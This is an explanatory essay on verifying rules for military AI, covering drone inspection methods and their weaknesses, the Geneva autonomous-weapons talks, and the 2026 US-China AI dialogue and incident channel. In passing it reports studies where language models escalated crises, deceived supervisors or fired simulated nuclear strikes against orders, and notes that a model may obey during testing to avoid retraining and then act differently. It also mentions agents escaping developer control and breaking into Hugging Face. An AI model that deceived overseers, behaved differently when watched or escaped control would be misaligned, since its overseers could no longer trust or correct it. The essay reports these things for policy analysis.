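Inspectors can count armed drones much as they count missiles, but the count does not show what the drones will do. Suppose two countries agree that no drone may fire until a person has approved the target, and one of them opens a hangar of 1,000 drones to inspectors. Each drone flies itself, picks out possible targets with its camera, sends a picture to an operator and waits for an answer. The inspectors test several, and none fires without approval.

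A few months later a war begins, and the enemy jams the radio link that carries the approvals. The owner's technicians plug in each drone and load an update that removes the wait for approval. A 50-megabyte update takes four seconds over a cable carrying 100 megabits a second. An inspector who came back would still count 1,000 drones, with the same chips, cameras and weight.

In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed several ways to establish whether a weapon contains AI and which of its functions AI could command. The methods are not meant to judge how good the AI's decisions are, and Mittelsteadt offers them as ideas for engineers to test.

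### Looking for AI chips

The simplest check is to open the weapon and look for processors designed to run AI. Running an AI model requires many simultaneous multiplications and fast access to memory, which specialised chips handle much better than ordinary ones. Mittelsteadt assumes that a military spending millions on an autonomous aircraft would pay for such chips. Inspectors don't see the software, and they learn few details of the design from looking at a circuit board.

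An ordinary processor can also run AI, though more slowly, and that may be enough for a small drone. Looking for AI chips works badly, too, where a treaty allows some AI. The drones in the example need an AI chip to navigate and recognise targets, so inspectors would find one both before and after the update. Mittelsteadt recommends chip inspection mainly as a way to decide which weapons need a closer look.

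### Parts of the weapon that AI must not control

Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors would not need to read all of a weapon's software, because a weapon is a collection of subsystems and only a few of them matter to any particular rule. Many experts have assumed that inspectors would need to read all of it, since a forbidden program could be hidden anywhere. No military is likely to agree to that, and inspectors would struggle to understand the code anyway.

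The owner would therefore divide the weapon into two kinds of zone. "Verification zones" contain the functions that AI must not control, such as releasing a missile, and inspectors may examine their code and hardware. "Quarantine zones" contain everything the owner wants to keep secret, probably including the operating system. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI and would trace where the firing mechanism gets its orders. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the weapon would fail the inspection.

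The owner can separate the zones physically, with no wire between them, or with a small program that Mittelsteadt calls a checkpoint. All orders would go through the checkpoint, which might let the navigation AI pass target coordinates to the weapon but block an order to fire. The program could be short enough for an inspector to read and understand.

However, a checkpoint is also software, and an update can replace it. Physical separation would be harder to undo in the example. If the firing circuit were wired only to the receiver for the operator's approval, new navigation software could not fire the weapon. To get around this, the owner would have to open and rewire each drone, which would take time and leave evidence for an inspector to find.

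Even then, the receiver cannot detect whether a person or a program sent the approval. The owner could leave the drones unchanged and install ground-station software that approves every target. Inspectors would have to trace the order back to the operator's desk, and the software there is just as easy to change.

Mittelsteadt concedes that many current weapons have subsystems too closely connected to divide into zones, that checkpoints could slow a weapon down, and that showing code to foreigners could help them attack it. Militaries would probably have to introduce zones gradually, as they replaced old weapons. The slow pace need not rule zones out, since the United States was still destroying its chemical weapons in 2021, more than two decades after it joined the treaty banning them.

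### Checking that the software stays the same

An inspection gives certainty only "in the very short term", as Mittelsteadt puts it, because the owner can change the code as soon as the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt's report suggests three ways to detect such a change.

| Method | What inspectors examine | What stays secret | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing | A fingerprint of the code, compared with the one from the first inspection | The code | The drone could show inspectors the old file while running another |
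| Obfuscation | A scrambled copy of the code that still works, compared with a later copy | How the code works, if nobody can unscramble it | In 2021 the best scrambling took about a day to break, and even a scrambled copy shows what the weapon can do |
| Radiation monitoring | The faint electromagnetic signals that the electronics give off while running | The code | Worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming also change the signals |

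Hashing is the most mature of the three. Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the weapon that hashes the code periodically and broadcasts the result. A signed attestation from the drone's chip would make it harder to present the wrong file, provided the other side trusts the chip. But broadcasting gives away the drone's position, so its owner would want to switch the device off in a war, when the temptation to change the software is greatest.

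Militaries also update software for legitimate reasons, such as fixing faults or responding to new threats, and every update changes the fingerprint. Inspectors would have to examine each new version or accept the owner's explanation. Fingerprinting only the code in a verification zone would reduce this work, since the program that waits for approval should need few changes.

In research that Mittelsteadt cites, radiation monitoring detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. That result may not carry over to AI models. Malicious software changes the instructions a processor carries out, but retraining a model without changing its design changes only the numbers being multiplied. The processor's radiation might hardly change even if a drone's model had been retrained to attack a different kind of vehicle. Mittelsteadt says researchers still need to study how well the method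 works on machine learning.

### Inspecting weights and predicting behaviour

All these checks cover only who can give an order or whether a file has changed. In a June 2026 position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, call for broader checks. They want several countries to check one another's military AI instead of each vouching for its own. The countries would first agree which components to open to inspection and how to protect the secrets in them. The candidates they list are model weights, code, training data and logs.

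Logs would be the most useful of these in the drone example, because they could show whether an operator had approved each shot. The weights would be the most sensitive and perhaps the least informative, because methods for interpreting them are still too immature to settle a dispute.

Fujimoto and Benz also propose using tamper-resistant equipment to track the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI. Limits on general-purpose AI are contentious because they could hold back civilian research, and a system restricted to the military would avoid some of this problem. They hypothesize that computing power is a better guide to danger in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this before anyone bases a treaty on it.

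Counting military chips may not reveal whether a weapon can fire without approval. A drone that does so needs no more training than one that waits for approval. An army could also have a company train the model in a civilian data centre and deliver the file, and the count would miss that training. Fujimoto and Benz themselves describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies.

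They write that nobody has a way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that some deceived their supervisors or launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders. Both studies used simulations and models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how often a current system would do the same. But they do show that a model can behave acceptably in most trials and very badly in a few.

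Testing can put an upper limit on how often such failures are likely to happen, but only under the conditions tested. If a drone flew 3,000 test missions and never fired at a forbidden target, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in this way on fewer than one in 1,000 missions of the same kind. In war, the drone would soon fly other kinds of missions. Fujimoto and Benz add that a model may obey during testing to avoid being retrained, and then act differently in use.

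They go too far in concluding that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if armed forces deployed models like these, because some rules do not depend on predicting what a model will decide. If only an operator's signal can close a weapon's firing circuit, the model cannot fire the weapon on its own, whether it is well-behaved or treacherous. Inspectors would need to understand the circuit and the source of the signal, but not how the model works. This works much less well when the AI advises a general instead of flying a drone, since the general can follow bad advice even if the model isn't connected to a weapon.

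Fujimoto and Benz also give arguments against their own position. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons, where attempts at verification failed partly because so many companies were involved and research skills had spread worldwide. They accept that treaties without credible verification may do little for security.

### The drafting mandate from Geneva

Governments are drafting rules on autonomous weapons anyway, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, the convention's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties put off deciding whether the text will be a binding protocol or a voluntary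 framework until drafting is finished.

Many governments had wanted more. In October, Peru's ambassador proposed negotiating a treaty and completing a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. Israel was also among the opponents, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

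JURIST describes the experts' task as drafting provisions and recommending a legal form, and mentions no instruction to work on verification. Earlier drafts didn't provide for verification either. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them, and investigate incidents through "internal mechanisms". Each state would also review any change that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks targets. The country in the example would therefore have to review the update that removed the operator, but it would conduct that review itself.

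The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigns for binding rules, did not ask for inspections either. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. It proposed adding a ban on those that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The experts could still propose outside checks, but any party could block them.

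Inspectors would also need to know which machines make up the weapon. On 4 September the experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. Aurel Sari explains in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", as a launcher is with its missile. The new wording also fits a loose network in which one sensor spots a target, a distant computer confirms it and whichever weapon is nearest attacks. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it isn't always possible to identify the machines beforehand.

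The description also depends on what the system is capable of. A drone that waits for approval might not meet it until the update arrives. If "capable" included anything an update could add, the description would cover nearly every armed drone with a camera and a decent processor. The experts will have to choose between a narrow definition that a technician can get around in four seconds and a broad one that covers weapons most armies already own.

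### Judging the attack or inspecting the drone

One response is to limit how states use a weapon instead of what it can do. Vaynman and Volpe recommend limits on use for AI in general, and the Geneva drafts mostly take this approach. A major advantage is that a software update cannot undo an attack. If a drone destroys a hospital, investigators can examine the ruins and hold the state responsible, whatever software the drone was running.

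Judging conduct works for rules about the effects of an attack, but much less well for a rule that a person must approve it, because the damage looks the same whether or not someone did. Investigators would need the drone's logs and the operator's records, which the accused state keeps and can alter. To make those records trustworthy, inspectors would have to examine the recording equipment before the war and arrange for the logs to be digitally signed or fingerprinted as the drone made them. Judging conduct under such a rule therefore still requires some inspection of the weapon.

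Supporters of inspection do not need it to be perfect. Mittelsteadt uses the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Inspections could meet that standard against a country that quietly changes its drones in peacetime. If the country had altered 5 per cent of the 1,000 drones, fingerprinting 60 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone.

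But a country that keeps the update on a shelf has altered none of them, and inspectors would find nothing wrong. The important quantity is then how long the owner would need to convert the fleet:

conversion time = number of drones × time per drone ÷ number of crews

If 20 crews each need a minute to load the update into a drone, they can convert all 1,000 drones in 50 minutes. If they have to open each drone and rewire a sealed firing circuit, at four hours per drone, they need more than eight days of continuous work. These figures are illustrative, but engineers could measure the real ones by giving a crew an inspected drone and timing the conversion.

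Eight days might be enough for the other side to notice and respond, especially in a crisis, when both governments fear that a drone could start a war by mistake. The eight days would matter little once a long war had begun and the inspectors had left. Inspection therefore seems worth attempting for drones that patrol borders in peacetime, but in wartime other countries would mostly have to judge the attacks rather than the software. Even in peacetime, inspection would have to start with new drones designed with a separate firing circuit that inspectors can see.

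## What governments have been willing to agree

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither government accepted a limit on the models it may build or agreed to let the other inspect anything.

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of that summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

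### A quarrel over copying

On 22 July American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was also investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had used advanced American chips illegally. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought Chinese retaliation could "scuttle" both the AI dialogue and Xi's planned visit to Washington.

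One form of retaliation that Beijing considered was restricting foreigners' access to Chinese models, which would have affected API accounts but not downloaded weights.

The two governments agreed on nothing in July and had no joint procedure for testing the accusation. To settle it, Anthropic would have had to show its query logs to someone China trusted, and Moonshot would have had to do the same with its training records.

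The talks survived, perhaps because each side saw some advantage in them. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued that discussing safety would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. If the former officials are right, China would also learn something about American weaknesses, so both sides would have reason to say little.

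### The warning system proposed in New York

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned talks as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. But China's commerce ministry said the AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of trade consultations, which also dealt with tariffs (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). A tariff dispute could therefore delay work on AI incidents.

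After the meeting Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two sides had agreed to keep talking, but the system was still only an American proposal.

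Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would need named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed way to classify incidents, but would not require the two governments to trust each other first.

Classification may be the hardest of these. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company. The US might have had nothing to report if the rule covered only attacks on the other country's networks, but it would have had to tell China about an embarrassing failure at a leading American company if the rule covered any AI system that escaped its developer's control.

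Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought the alert system would be easy to achieve but doubted that the two sides would use it effectively. He also pointed out that the plan did not involve companies. A company such as OpenAI or Moonshot would probably notice an incident before its government did, so the system would work only if companies had to tell their governments quickly. Earlier direct lines between the two countries have also failed. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

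Governments would also have to want to report. Roughly, a government gains from reporting an incident when

p × M > D

A government benefits from reporting an incident if p × M is greater than D, where p is the chance that the other side would otherwise trace the incident to it, M is the harm if the other side then mistook the incident for an attack, and D is the harm from admitting the failure. If M is 10 and D is 2, reporting is worthwhile when p is above 20 per cent. The chance may well be that high for an AI agent that has broken into a foreign bank, but probably not for one that misbehaved inside a secret laboratory. A reporting system could therefore stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it would reveal little that a government could otherwise keep hidden.

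### Two announcements in Washington

The United States and China agreed to the alert system during Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments that they have established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and expected the next exchange "by November", while China expected it "in November".

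The wording does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Each side could test the channel by using it, but neither could check that the other had reported every incident. If the United States learned of ten Chinese incidents from its own sources and China had reported nine of them, that would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that China was also reporting incidents that outsiders cannot detect.

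The Chinese account of the meeting also said that people must keep AI under control. But the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

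Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, on the day the new American rule on rented chips took effect. At the summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Bessent announced the main AI result on American television the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed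 to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Outsiders could not verify either version. Confirming that a person gave the order to fire is already hard with a drone, and would be harder inside a military headquarters. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could describe an officer who has ten seconds to approve a plan that an AI system wrote.

It is unclear whether the exchange on testing or the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip restrictions to strain relations.

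Those restrictions may also give Washington less leverage than it hopes. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. An offer to sell more of them would probably not persuade China to admit inspectors.

### Building confidence without inspectors

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, prefers to call the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand and contact each other so that an accident is less likely to grow into a war. She argues against judging the agreement as arms control, since it does not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power between them, or provide for verification or enforcement.

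She bases her case on a danger both governments recognise. Armed forces can use AI to analyse intelligence, recommend targets and help with command, and a mistake could mislead a nuclear-armed government in a crisis. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. If one side warned that a strange event was an accident, the warning would be useful even without proof, because the other side could weigh it against its own intelligence.

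Lonergan also acknowledges that competition between the two countries makes such cooperation harder. She quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan makes AI a priority. Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so the two governments might disagree about which incidents are serious. And because the measures are voluntary, either side could stop answering in the middle of a crisis, when a warning would matter most.

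Confidence-building measures can become stricter over time. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European countries, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union agreed to announce military exercises of more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 and gave participants a right to inspect one another's exercises on the ground. The AI equivalent would be advance notice of large training runs, followed later by a right to visit the data centre. But the change from Helsinki to Stockholm took 11 years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a notification threshold set at the start of those 11 years would be about 177,000 times too high by the end.

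### A joint paper on verification

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by 12 American, Chinese and European researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. They argue that verification could widen the scope for cooperation, because each country could make commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping its own.

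The first step is to turn general goals, such as "humans must control AI", into claims specific enough to check. Amodo suggests, for example, the claim that the model running on certain chips is the one that passed a particular set of tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. The firm wants governments and companies to say which claims matter most, because some verification tools can check only one claim.

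Shih and colleagues describe three approaches that could work together, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Audits and staff interviews would count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and cable taps and power meters as infrastructure.

Of the three approaches, oversight could probably start soonest, while proofs covering a whole large training run are much further away. Shih and colleagues say that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

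The two countries could also begin joint research without agreeing on a treaty. One scheme that Harack and colleagues consider workable needs special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to check sensitive records without exposing them. Engineers from both countries could build a small version with invented data. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete verification system and the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. An agreement to exchange power readings from two ordinary data centres would reveal little about either country's best models but would establish who collects the readings and who may question them.

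### Four possible bargains

Governments could agree to much more than incident warnings. Each bargain below requires more access than the one before it, and the two countries have accepted only the first.

| Bargain | What a party gives up | Evidence the other side needs | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of incidents | Secrecy about its own failures | The warning itself, compared with network records and intelligence | Agreed in September, with no published procedures |
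| Shared testing | Some test methods, and perhaps early access to its models | Results that others can repeat, and proof that the tested model is the released one | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
| Declared training runs | Secrecy about when it trains large models and how large they are | Chip counts, site visits and checks on unexplained chip-hours | Proposed by researchers |
| Caps on training | The freedom to build stronger models | A nearly complete chip register, and checks on how owners use the chips | Proposed by researchers |

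**Shared testing** has the best prospects of the three that remain. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that many governments and laboratories already want developers to test for the same severe dangers before releasing a model. A framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia requires such tests, and one from the Emirati company G42 requires them as models become more capable. The paper predicts that governments will keep some tests secret, while scientists standardise others for anyone to use.

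Each side would give up little by swapping test methods, but swapping results would require each to believe the other's figures, even if a hash commitment showed which model the developer had tested. Testing each other's models directly would give better evidence, but the US would have to concede more than China. US testers can already download Kimi K3 and study it without permission, whereas the strongest American models are closed, so the US government would have to let Chinese testers use models that it is trying to keep Chinese companies from copying.

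Unlike incident warnings, a duty to declare training runs, as in the treaty Daley considered, would require inspectors at data centres, because both sides would have to search for undeclared runs.

Caps would require governments to give up the most. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training, while letting people keep using existing safe applications. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that might stop it from catching up. An equal cap on new training runs would help China catch up with the American leaders, as long as its developers were still below the limit. But the United States would then be giving up more than China, and American officials call their country's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

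The think tank IFP proposes an option between shared testing and declared runs. It wants the United States to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them. The proposal follows a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The guidelines would not be binding, but officials would have to decide which measurements they would trust in order to write them.

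### Countries outside the talks

A bilateral agreement on chips would have gaps wherever other countries host data centres. Chinese companies rent processors in Malaysia, for example, and inspectors would need the Malaysian government's permission to examine them. A host government that allowed inspections would risk exposing local customers' data and losing foreign tenants who dislike inspection. It would probably want something in return, such as reliable access to advanced chips or a role in running the inspections.

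Countries that depend on foreign models have different interests. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed that Washington could cut off its allies, and Beijing's July threat showed that Chinese providers might be no more dependable. Even so, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. Those countries have good reason to ask for downloadable weights instead of API access.

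The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the secretary-general called there for a global governance system. The UN Scientific Advisory Board had already observed that rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely on oversight bodies and on developers' reports about their own models. It warned governments that such reports are not verification and do not replace outside checks. The same objection applies to the US-China incident channel, in which each government reports on itself.

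Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office says the compact would cover disclosing risks and incidents, independent checks, human oversight and beneficial uses.

Negotiators would have to decide who does the independent checks. If each country appoints its own auditors, the compact may improve safety at home but do little to reassure rivals. Foreign inspectors would reassure them more, but the United States belongs to the G20, and Trump had rejected global AI regulation 11 days earlier. Governments in Geneva have likewise agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons without deciding whether they will be binding.

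Incident disclosure may be easier to extend to more countries. Under the present plan, Washington would have a channel for warning Beijing about a runaway American AI agent, but a Malaysian hospital under attack from the same agent might get no warning. IFP also suggests that national AI institutes develop verification methods together, which would let countries without a leading AI company help decide what counts as adequate evidence.
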